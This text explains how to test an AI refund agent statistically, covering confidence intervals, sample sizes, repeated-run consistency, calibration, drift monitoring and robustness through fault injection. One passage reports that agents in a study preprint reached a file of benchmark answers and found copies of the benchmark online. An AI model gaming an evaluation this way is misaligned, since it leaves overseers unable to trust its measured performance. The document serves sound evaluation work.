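In an audit of the 27.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, OpenAI also found that at least 59.4 per cent had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. These tasks make up at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. The best score had risen by only six percentage points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, so the faulty checks could easily have hidden further progress.

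The refund policy is simpler than a programming project, but staff can still misread it. Before the run, two people should separately work out the correct outcome of each case, and a third should settle any disagreement. Suppose the shop skips this and later discovers that the agent was right in 8 of its 16 apparent failures. The agent's score rises to 392 out of 400, and the lower end of the range from 93.6 to 96.1 per cent, which is enough to pass. But rechecking only the failures can never lower the score, so the recheck should include a random selection of the successes.

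A script can check a payment against the answer key, but someone or something has to read a reply to judge whether it misstates a customer's rights. Testers increasingly use another language model for this. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against treating that model's scores as human scores. In simulations that did so, the usual statistical tests found differences that didn't exist, even when the model and human graders agreed closely.

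Arawjo recommends correcting the score with *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a smaller set of human grades to estimate the AI grader's bias. For example, suppose an AI grader passes 97 per cent of 2,000 replies. Staff grade 200 of those replies and pass 188, while the AI grader passed 194 of the same 200. The AI grader passed 6 too many in 200, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected score is 94 per cent. If the two disagreed on eight replies in all, the margin of error is nearly 3 points either way, mostly because there are only 200 human grades.

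Grading more replies by machine would hardly reduce that margin. A related problem arises when comparing two agents. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that if a grader favours one agent's style, adding cases does not remove the error, and only adding graders helps.

### What 384 out of 400 shows

The range of plausible rates is a *confidence interval*. A 95 per cent interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in its statistics handbook, gives the formula for the Wilson interval:

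lower end = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The formula for the upper end is the same, except that it has a plus sign before the square root. With p = 0.96 and n = 400, the numerator for the lower end is 0.96 + 0.0048 − 0.0198 = 0.9450, and the denominator is 1.0096. The interval runs from 93.6 to 97.5 per cent. Since the lower end is below the 95 per cent threshold, the shop hasn't shown that the agent meets it.

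Many people use a simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem and works well for large samples but fails badly for small ones. If an agent gets 20 out of 20, the simple interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies certainty, whereas Wilson's runs from 83.9 to 100. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true rates. Even at 100 questions, the simple 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian ones, which combine the results with a starting assumption about the rate. Many evaluators report no statistics at all. Arawjo cites a review of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16 per cent reported any.

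To find how many cases the shop needs, set the lower end equal to the threshold, t, and solve for n:

n = z²t(1 − t)/(p − t)²

For p = 0.96 and t = 0.95, this gives 3.84 × 0.0475/0.0001, or about 1,825 cases. The difference between the score and the threshold matters most, because halving it quadruples the number of cases. NIST also gives a one-sided version, with z = 1.645, for testers who need only one end of the interval. That would reduce the requirement to about 1,285 cases, but the agent would still fail a 400-case test, because the lower end of the interval would be 94.1 per cent. The shop should choose a version before the test, since a tester who chooses afterwards will be tempted to use the one that the agent passes.

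The same equation gives the pass mark for a test of 400 cases. The agent passes with 389 or more correct, and a score of 371 or fewer shows that it is below the threshold. A score from 372 to 388 is inconclusive. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, has a third verdict for such results, because calling them "pass" or "fail" would hide the lack of evidence. The shop can follow an inconclusive result with a larger test on fresh cases. It can't keep adding cases and checking until the agent passes, because each check gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck.

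Even 1,825 cases may not be enough. If the agent's true rate is exactly 96 per cent, it will score below 96 about half the time, and then it won't pass. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the number of cases that limits both kinds of mistake, passing a bad agent and failing a good one. With the shop's threshold, and an 80 per cent chance that a good agent passes, it becomes

n = [0.84√(f(1 − f)) + 1.96√(0.05 × 0.95)]² / (0.05 − f)²

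where f is the agent's true failure rate.

| True success rate | Cases needed for an 80 per cent chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 96 per cent | About 3,500 |
| 97 per cent | About 810 |
| 98 per cent | About 330 |
| 99 per cent | About 160 |

Improving the agent may therefore be cheaper than enlarging the test. A supplier needs thousands of cases to show that an agent meets the threshold if it barely does, but only a few hundred if the agent is much better.

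### When no failures turn up

The shop may hope to see no critical failures, such as disclosing a customer's address. If the agent avoids critical failures with probability s on each request, the chance that it avoids them in n independent requests is sⁿ. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, an agent with s of 0.99 or lower has less than a 5 per cent chance of handling 299 cases without a critical failure. If the agent does so, the shop can have 95 per cent confidence that s is at least 0.99. In general, the number of cases needed to show a rate of at least s with this confidence is ln(0.05)/ln(s), rounded up.

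Medical researchers use the same calculation for side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, apply it to a cancer drug that can destroy hearing in up to 31 per cent of patients. If seven patients take the drug with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90 per cent confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31 per cent. That may justify a bigger trial, but it is far from enough to show that the treatment is safe.

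If n test cases produce no failures, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. After 400 cases without a critical failure, the limit is about 0.75 per cent. For a shop with 10,000 requests a month, that could mean up to about 75 critical failures a month. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups.

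A rule that permits no failures will often reject good agents. An agent that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 74 per cent chance of passing 299 cases without a failure. If the shop allows one failure, it needs 473 cases to show the same 99 per cent, but this agent's chance of passing rises to 92 per cent. The shop has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it starts with 299 cases and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, an agent with a true rate of 99 per cent will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

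These figures are valid only if the tester would notice a failure. A script that checks only the refund amount will miss every disclosure, however many cases it runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report none.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A score can describe the agent's performance on these 400 requests alone, or on all requests like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

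Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy have different intervals because they are uncertain for different reasons. Suppose the agent gets the same 384 requests right and the same 16 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 96 per cent. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain because another 400 requests might include more hard ones, so the interval of 93.6 to 97.5 per cent still applies. Future customers won't send the same 400 messages, so the shop needs generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy would suit a fixed list of cases that the agent must handle, such as one example of every rule in the refund policy.

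According to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST's summary of the report, evaluators often don't make clear whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models may differ significantly on a benchmark even when there isn't enough evidence to tell them apart on the wider set of questions.

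Keller and colleagues also try out a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM), a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form, it assumes that

ln(P/(1 − P)) = a − d

where P is the chance of a correct answer, a is the AI model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The evaluator treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. With an ability of 3, a model has a 95 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 73 per cent chance on one of difficulty 2. An ordinary average treats both questions alike, whereas a GLMM estimates how hard each one is and how much difficulty varies.

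The researchers compared the methods on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). When the GLMM fitted the data well, it gave similar accuracy figures to the simpler methods but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so testers shouldn't rely on their own sense of which refund requests are difficult.

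A GLMM can also distinguish two patterns behind the same average. The models scored about 83 per cent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent across attempts at the same question, but did much better on some questions than on others. On the arguments, they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. In the shop, the first pattern would mean that particular requests keep failing, which engineers can investigate. The second would mean that a customer might get a different answer by asking again, which testers can detect only by repeating cases.

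The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions and enough data to support them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of benchmarks for agents, recommends ordinary GLMMs only when the data are dense, and prefers Bayesian or nonparametric methods when they are sparse. For several of the benchmarks it analysed, the data were consistent with no real difference between the models. The shop has one agent and one attempt at each of 400 requests, which isn't enough to distinguish a hard request from bad luck. A Wilson interval is probably all it needs.

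### What a good average can hide

The 400 random requests include only about 20 damage claims, so the score of 384 could be made up of 368 out of 380 routine requests and 16 out of 20 damage claims. The agent would then be failing one in five customers whose goods arrived broken, while scoring 96 per cent overall. With 20 cases, the Wilson interval for damage claims runs from 58 to 92 per cent, so the shop would have little idea how bad the problem was. To measure a rate near 80 per cent to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 250 damage claims. It should sample these separately, then weight the results by how common damage claims are when calculating the overall score.

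Wiesbrock gives a more serious example, a railway system that may miss at most one person in 100 million on the track. Suppose it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the groups are the same size, the average is about one in 100 million and the system passes, even though it fails the requirement for half the population. Wiesbrock would require the system to meet the limit for each group. Testing each group takes many more cases. If the shop tests 20 groups of customers, it should also expect about one of the 95 per cent intervals to miss the true rate by chance.

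Averages also treat all failures as equal. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) describes software that spots vehicles in aerial images. False alarms matter more on a short reconnaissance mission, because they can overwhelm the person making quick decisions, while missed vehicles matter more in long-term surveillance. Similarly, an agent that wrongly refuses 16 refunds and one that wrongly pays 16 both score 96 per cent, but the first loses customers and the second loses money. The shop should count the two kinds of error separately.

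The misread comma, the costliest error in the earlier example, happened once in 10,000 requests. A random sample of 400 has a 96 per cent chance of missing an error that rare. To show by sampling that it happens less than once in 10,000 requests, the tester would need about 30,000 cases without the error.

This is the main difficulty with putting statistical testing first. Nessler and colleagues accept that random cases can't measure resistance to attack, but the comma caused this payment without an attacker. The £100 limit in the refund tool would have stopped it, and a programmer can check that limit by reading a few lines of code and trying some amounts above and below it. Where ordinary software can block an expensive failure, the shop should build and check that software before spending money on a large sample.

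## Testing reliability over repeated runs and in service

A customer who asks the refund agent the same question twice may get two different answers. The 400-case test ran each request once, so it measured the agent's average success rate but not whether the agent would succeed again on the same request.

A language model's output varies partly because the model usually chooses each word with some randomness, which a setting called *temperature* controls. But even a temperature of zero doesn't make the model fully repeatable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding errors depend on the order in which a computer does its sums, and that the server's load can affect the result. The shop can't eliminate this variation, so it has to measure it.

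### One success or five

Researchers use two measures of success over k runs of the same task. *Pass@k* is the share of tasks the agent solves in at least one run, and *pass^k* is the share it solves in all of them. If the agent solves a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, it solves the task at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and every time with probability pᵏ.

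Agent A has a 90 per cent chance of solving each task on each run, while agent B always solves the same 90 per cent of tasks and never solves the rest. Both score about 90 per cent on a single run. Over five runs, agent A solves almost every task at least once, but it solves only about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) of them all five times. Agent B scores 90 per cent on both measures.

The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep the one that works needs only one success. The shop pays out on the first answer, so its agent must be right every time. This consistency matters most when the policy forbids a refund. If the agent correctly refuses 90 per cent of the time, a customer who asks five times has a 41 per cent chance of getting the money.

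Rabanser and colleagues also measure repeatability separately from success. Their *outcome consistency* is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. A task scores 1 if the outcome is always the same and 0 if the agent succeeds exactly half the time. With many runs, agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. Agent B scores 1, because the formula gives 1 both for tasks it always solves and for tasks it never does.

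With only five runs, agent A would score about 0.71 on average, and an agent that guessed by tossing a coin would score 0.2 instead of 0. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of runs. Even then, figures from the study's preprint are not comparable with later ones, because the formula has since changed. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the original formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed even once, which made agents look less consistent than they were.

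Rabanser and colleagues prefer agent B's kind of failure, because engineers can find it and guard against it. If agent B always fails on orders with two discount codes, ordinary software can send those orders to staff. To reduce agent A's failures, the shop could have it propose each refund five times before paying, and follow the majority. If the runs err independently, the majority will be right 99.1 per cent of the time, at roughly five times the cost. Voting would not help agent B, so the shop needs repeated runs to find out which remedy will work.

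It could take 100 of its 400 requests at random and run each one five times. Staff would have to restore the order database after every run, because an order that already shows a refund would change the test. Agent B's outcome never changes on a given request, so its 500 results would count as only 100 independent cases under the correction in the previous section. Fresh requests are therefore better for estimating an average, and repeats are worth running only to measure consistency.

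### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that came out between March 2024 and May 2026:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 with medium reasoning, and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, much like the shop's problem. Its agent changes bookings and pays refunds for an airline, and solves a task if the database ends up in the correct state. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

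Each model attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model supported it. The researchers then reworded the tasks with typos and abbreviations, made some tool calls fail, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check. The study left out deliberate attacks. It counts robustness as part of reliability, as ISO/IEC 25059 does, but reports separate scores.

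Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. On the tracker, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. A model with middling accuracy has the lowest consistency. The least accurate model, Claude 3 Haiku, scores 0.80 for consistency because it fails so consistently.

Three of the tracker's pages, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, give these results for the 26 airline tasks:

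| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to new data formats | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Tasks with no broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |

Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 19 points and outcome consistency by 0.03. With 26 tasks, one task going from four successes in five runs to five adds 0.025 to outcome consistency, so the 0.03 rise is hardly evidence that consistency improved.

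Agents were less consistent on open-ended work. The study's overall consistency score also covers the actions an agent takes and the resources it uses. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. Across the models, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

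Each robustness score is accuracy after a change divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 for tool faults and new formats. Scores varied more when requests were reworded, ranging from 0.76 to 0.96 averaged over both benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models can cope with technical failures but not with a rephrased request.

The faults may have been too mild. The test software interfered with 20 per cent of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries each of those calls up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30, 50 and 70 per cent. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5 per cent, of the faults would persist after all three retries. If the researchers ran the code as published, only about 2 per cent of the agent's calls returned a failure to it. A score near 1 under those conditions is little evidence of how the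 agent would cope with an order database that stays down for an hour.

GPT-5.5 showed the opposite of the general pattern on τ-bench. Rewording did not lower its accuracy, but new data formats cut it from 79.5 to about 73 per cent, which would exceed the shop's limit of 3 points for any one change. Claude 3 Haiku kept nearly all its accuracy under every change, but its accuracy was low to begin with.

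Recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but some of their violations were still serious. The most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers scored each task by its worst violation, counting low severity as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6 per cent of τ-bench tasks, and those tasks averaged 0.6, so at least a fifth of them must have included a high-severity violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but serious harm.

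### Whether the agent can tell when it is wrong

If the agent gave low confidence ratings to the refunds it was about to get wrong, staff could check those and leave the rest alone. This depends on two properties. *Calibration* is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Discrimination* is the extent to which successes get higher ratings than failures.

To score calibration, the tester groups answers by confidence, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, and subtracts the result from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so uninformative ratings score 0.5. The *Brier score* combines calibration and discrimination. In the study's version, it is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where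 the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Here are three agents that each handle 80 of 100 requests correctly:

| Confidence ratings | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every request | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% on the 80 successes, 85% on the 20 failures | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 95% on 80 requests (76 successes), 20% on the other 20 (4 successes) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

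The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its ratings to decide which refunds to check. The second is badly overconfident about its failures, but a threshold of 90 per cent would catch all of them once the shop had enough past results to know where to set it. With the third, the shop can send the 20 refunds with low ratings to staff and expect the agent to get 95 per cent of the rest right.

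Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On τ-bench, it rose from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, and discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.72. On GAIA, discrimination hardly improved across the models and got worse for some of the newest. Even on τ-bench, for most models, keeping only the highest-rated answers was no better than choosing at random, although Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

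The shop would therefore be unwise to let the agent's own ratings decide which refunds staff see. The study also collected ratings after each task had ended, whereas the shop would need them before paying the refund. A fixed rule, such as checking every refund above £50, doesn't depend on the agent detecting its own mistakes.

Mistakes in the answer key can badly distort calibration scores, because a rightly confident agent looks overconfident when the key is wrong. According to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability, measured by the Brier score, was 0.56 on all 50 airline tasks and 0.78 on the 26 checked tasks.

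### How far the results reach

Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general, and 26 tasks are few even for airline customer service. The researchers used one *scaffold* (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different one could change the results. They acknowledge that the model that judged safety may have made mistakes. They also warn that a temperature of zero could make agents look more reliable than they would be at the most accurate settings. Agents could also look less reliable than they are, because a language model plays the customer in τ-bench and some of the variation between runs may come from its messages.

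In the preprint's GAIA tests, the agents could reach a file that contained the answers, and some found copies of the benchmark online. The researchers closed these routes for the final version, so its GAIA results are better evidence than the preprint's.

Rabanser and colleagues dispute the objection that reliability will improve automatically as models do. An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but two agents with the same lower accuracy can behave very differently. If an agent's average success rate is a, and its runs are independent, the share of tasks it can be expected to solve five times out of five lies between a⁵ and a. At 80 per cent, the best average on the tracker, that range runs from 33 to 80 per cent. It narrows to 95 to 99 per cent at an average of 99 per cent, and to 99.5 to 99.9 per cent at an average of 99.9.

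So the reply is right for the models in the study, but it weakens as accuracy rises. Rabanser and colleagues expect harder benchmarks to keep models short of perfect scores, but the shop only needs a model that can handle its refunds. If the agent reached 99.9 per cent on real requests, repeated runs would add very little, although the shop would still have to test it with reworded messages and broken tools.

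AI companies have released newer models since the study. Princeton's team had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, according to its tracker, and average scores from elsewhere can't replace that test. GPT-5.1 was first on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* leaderboard, which covers a related airline test, with 80.0 per cent on 20 November 2026, but that figure is an average success rate. OpenRouter passes requests on to the companies that host models, and it uses the test mainly to compare those hosts. The shop therefore has good reason to test its agent through the same host that will serve its customers.

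### Failures per request

Once the agent is in service, the shop will collect failures even if it doesn't plan to. A count of failures means little without a measure of use, which reliability engineers call *exposure*. If the agent fails on 100 of 10,000 requests in October and 180 of 30,000 in December, the number of failures has risen by 80 per cent, but the rate has fallen from 10 to 6 per 1,000 requests.

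Pan and colleagues show how far counts can mislead with data on self-driving cars. Companies that test such cars on California's roads must report disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode. The researchers reanalysed 479 of them from December 2017 to November 2019, together with the miles driven. They modelled each company's monthly count as a *Poisson* variable, the usual choice for independent events, with an average of

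exp(α + βt) × miles

where t is the month, α sets the company's starting rate and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of that rate.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1%, could be chance |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8%, could be chance |

Waymo has the best record of the four per mile, despite having the highest count, because it drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox drove fewer than 100,000 miles, and its rate was about seven times Waymo's.

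The trends need a second correction. In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its average, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice their average, perhaps because bad months clustered or the routes changed. The standard error of Waymo's trend must therefore be multiplied by about √2, which raises it from 0.011 to 0.016. The estimated trend of −0.021 looks like weak evidence of improvement before this correction but could easily be chance after it. Pan and colleagues conclude that Cruise and Pony AI were measurably improving, and that the right course for Waymo was to keep monitoring.

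Even the disengagement rates per mile don't rank the fleets by safety. A disengagement is not a crash, the count misses dangerous driving that nobody interrupted, and the fleets and their routes differed.

Pan and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's exposure in hours of work or tool calls. The shop might record both requests and tool calls, because a request that takes ten calls has more chances to go wrong than one that takes two. It also has to look for failures itself, because customers complain when a refund is too small but few will report receiving £3 too much. If staff grade a random sample of 200 conversations each week, the shop will have a failure rate that doesn't depend on customer complaints.

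### Noticing drift

The agent's performance can *drift*, or change gradually, because customers, policies or the underlying model have changed. Suppose its usual failure rate is 3 per cent, so staff expect about 6 failures in the weekly sample. If the shop investigates whenever they find 12 or more, it will have about one false alarm a year. If the true rate doubles to 6 per cent, each weekly sample has a 54 per cent chance of raising the alarm, so the shop will notice after about two weeks on average. Lowering the threshold to 10 failures raises that weekly chance to 77 per cent, but also increases false alarms to about four a year. Pan and colleagues advise choosing a method by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of late detection.

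An alarm doesn't show what caused it, but *sentinel cases*, a fixed set of requests that the shop reruns regularly, can help. Pan and colleagues list errors on these cases among the signs of drift. If the sentinel score falls although the shop has changed nothing, the supplier has probably altered the model. If the score holds steady while live failures rise, the customers or their requests have probably changed. The agent's handovers to staff are another useful signal and take no effort to collect.

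In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain why this is harder in practice. They drew on three workshops and 87 papers, and sorted monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works, whether its infrastructure keeps running, how people interact with it, its security, its legal compliance, and its wider effects on society. The shop's weekly sample mostly covers the first kind.

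Participants in Rao and colleagues' study said that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Measures that suit one use often don't suit another, and a system that varies from run to run produces uncertain results. Companies that deploy a model often can't see inside it, and suppliers release new versions faster than their customers can check them. Monitoring also takes money and skilled staff, and competition discourages companies from committing either to oversight. The study reports what people in the field said and what others have written, so it can't show how common each problem is.

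Participants worried that human reviewers can't keep up as a system grows. That is true of staff who approve each payment, but a random sample of 200 requests estimates the failure rate about equally well whether the agent handles 2,500 requests a week or 25,000. Privacy is a harder problem because the transcripts contain names, addresses and purchases. Removing the names may not be enough, since times and details of activity can still identify someone. The shop should decide who may read the transcripts, and how long to keep them, before it starts collecting them.

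### Incident records

A failure log is most useful if it shows whether a correction worked. Pan and colleagues recommend a method from older industries, the *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*. For each failure, the shop would record the agent's version, the tools it used, the permissions it checked, the severity of the failure and the correction. The shop would also record total use, to compare failure rates before and after the correction.

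If the agent fails 60 times in the 20,000 requests before a repair and 40 in the 20,000 after it, the difference is 20, with a standard error of √(60 + 40), or 10. That is borderline evidence that the repair worked. If the failures cluster as much as Waymo's disengagements did, the standard error is about 14, and the evidence is weak.

Other companies' incidents are harder to learn from. Several public databases collect reports of AI failures, but Rao and colleagues note that each uses its own criteria, and a workshop participant complained that the selection depends heavily on news coverage. The Princeton team's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) cites aviation, where anonymous reports in a standard form have greatly improved safety. Pan and colleagues use incident stories only to classify causes, because the stories don't include how much people used the systems. The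 shop can search these databases for failures to test for, but it can't use them to estimate how often its own agent will fail.

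## Testing robustness to altered inputs and conditions

The refund agent handled 384 of 400 representative requests correctly. To test its robustness, the tester alters those requests, or the tools the agent relies on, and reruns the requests. The agent fails the test if any of the six changes on the shop's list, such as paraphrases or a lookup that times out, lowers its success rate by more than 3 percentage points.

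### Choosing the changes

ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025), a draft standard on statistical methods for neural networks, describes two ways to compile such a list. Testers can start from the intended use and break it down, for example by dividing a driverless car's surroundings into weather, lighting and road conditions. They can also start from failures that occurred in use, which is how the shop learned about decimal commas.

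Under the draft, testers should also specify the intensity of each change. The envelope allows about one misspelt word in twenty, so the tester might try one in ten and then one in five. If the agent scores 95 per cent at one in ten and 71 per cent at one in five, testing only at one in ten would miss the drop.

| What changes | Mild version | Strong version | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | One word in ten misspelt | One word in five misspelt | The same refund |
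| Wording | One sentence rephrased | The whole message rewritten | The same refund |
| Photo of damage | Slight blur | Too blurred to show the scratch | The same decision if mild, a request for a new photo if strong |
| Order lookup | A reply after 20 seconds | No reply during the whole conversation | The same refund if mild, a handover if strong |
| Order data | Fields in a new order | Fields with new names | The same refund, or a handover if the names are unclear |

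The photo would matter if the shop added a model that judges pictures of damaged goods. Wang and colleagues list the usual image corruptions: blur, rain and snow, changes in brightness, flips, and distortion during transmission. Software can add most of these to a clean picture. ISO/IEC's draft calls the clean and altered versions a *minimal pair* if they differ only in the property under test. The alternative is to compare two separate sets of real photos, such as customers' photos from July and from December. But the December set may also contain more coats, so poor light might not be the cause of a lower score.

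For text, one method in the draft randomly swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors. Testers can also translate a message into French and back to imitate a customer using a translation app.

Someone then has to check that altering a message hasn't changed the right answer. "The kettle stopped working" and "I no longer want the kettle" sound like paraphrases, but they may require different responses under the policy. A delivery date of 03/04 could mean 3 April or 4 March, so the right response may be to ask which is meant. Two people should compare every altered message with its original before the run, so that the agent's responses can't influence their judgment.

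Some changes *should* alter the result. If the policy allows returns for 30 days, changing the delivery date from 20 days ago to 40 days ago should change the agent's decision from a refund to a refusal. An agent that ignored dates would be stable under unfamiliar date formats, but it couldn't apply the policy correctly. The draft therefore distinguishes *stability*, where the output should stay the same, from *sensitivity*, where it should change within set limits.

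A tester without an answer key can check whether the agent's answer stays the same after a change that shouldn't affect it, a method known as *metamorphic testing*. This takes little effort, but an agent that gives the same wrong answer twice will pass.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately damaging a system's tools or surroundings in a test. Pan and colleagues list three kinds of fault for agents: crashes, omissions and wrong values. In the shop, the order lookup might stop working, leave out the discount, or return the wrong price.

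Wrong values are probably the hardest to notice because the agent receives a normal-looking reply. Suppose a software update renames the field for the price the customer paid and reuses the old name for the list price. The agent would read £30 for the shirt instead of £27 and get no error message.

The effect of a fault also depends on its timing. If the refund tool times out before it pays, the agent can safely try again. If it pays £27 and then times out before confirming, a second try gives the customer £54 in total, which the £100 limit would not prevent. The tester should inject the fault at both points and check the payment records, since the agent may mistakenly report one refund when the shop has paid two. Engineers can prevent the double payment by giving each refund a unique reference and having the payment software reject duplicates.

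Faults are often too rare for ordinary sampling. If the lookup times out in one request per thousand, a sample of 400 has a 67 per cent chance of containing no timeouts. The tester therefore causes a timeout in every conversation. The resulting failure rate is a fair forecast for a day when the order database is down, but not for normal service. If the agent mishandles 40 per cent of timeouts, a shop with 10,000 requests a month will normally have only about 4 additional failures a month.

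The tester also has to decide where to inject the fault, because surrounding software can repair it before the agent sees it, as retries did in the study by Rabanser and colleagues. If the shop's own software retries failed lookups, the test should include those retries and record how many faults reached the agent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Tan and others, who disrupted agents' web traffic and found that reliability depended on the software around the agent as well as on the model.

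### Comparing the same cases in pairs

The shop paraphrases all 400 requests and runs them again:

| | Right after paraphrasing | Wrong after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 354 | 30 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 10 |

The agent now gets 360 right, so its success rate has fallen from 96 to 90 per cent. To find out whether chance could explain the drop, the tester applies *McNemar's test*, which uses only the 36 requests whose result changed. If paraphrasing made no difference overall, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 6 would be about 7 in 100,000.

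It shows that paraphrasing does some harm, but the shop needs to know whether the harm exceeds 3 points. If b requests go from right to wrong, c go from wrong to right, and n is the total, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the fall is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

With b = 30, c = 6 and n = 400, this gives 6 points plus or minus 2.9, or 3.1 to 8.9. Even the lower end is above 3, so the agent fails.

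If the tester had treated the two runs as separate samples of 400, the interval would have been 2.5 to 9.5 points and the result inconclusive. Pairing helps because both runs contain the same easy and hard requests, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

The agent passes only if the whole interval is below 3 points. Suppose another change turns 10 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. The fall is 1 point and the upper end of the interval is 2.96, so the agent just passes. If instead 20 answers get worse and 16 get better, the fall is still 1 point, but the upper end is 3.9, so the shop can't be sure the fall is below 3 points. Readers can't see this difference if a report gives only the two success rates.

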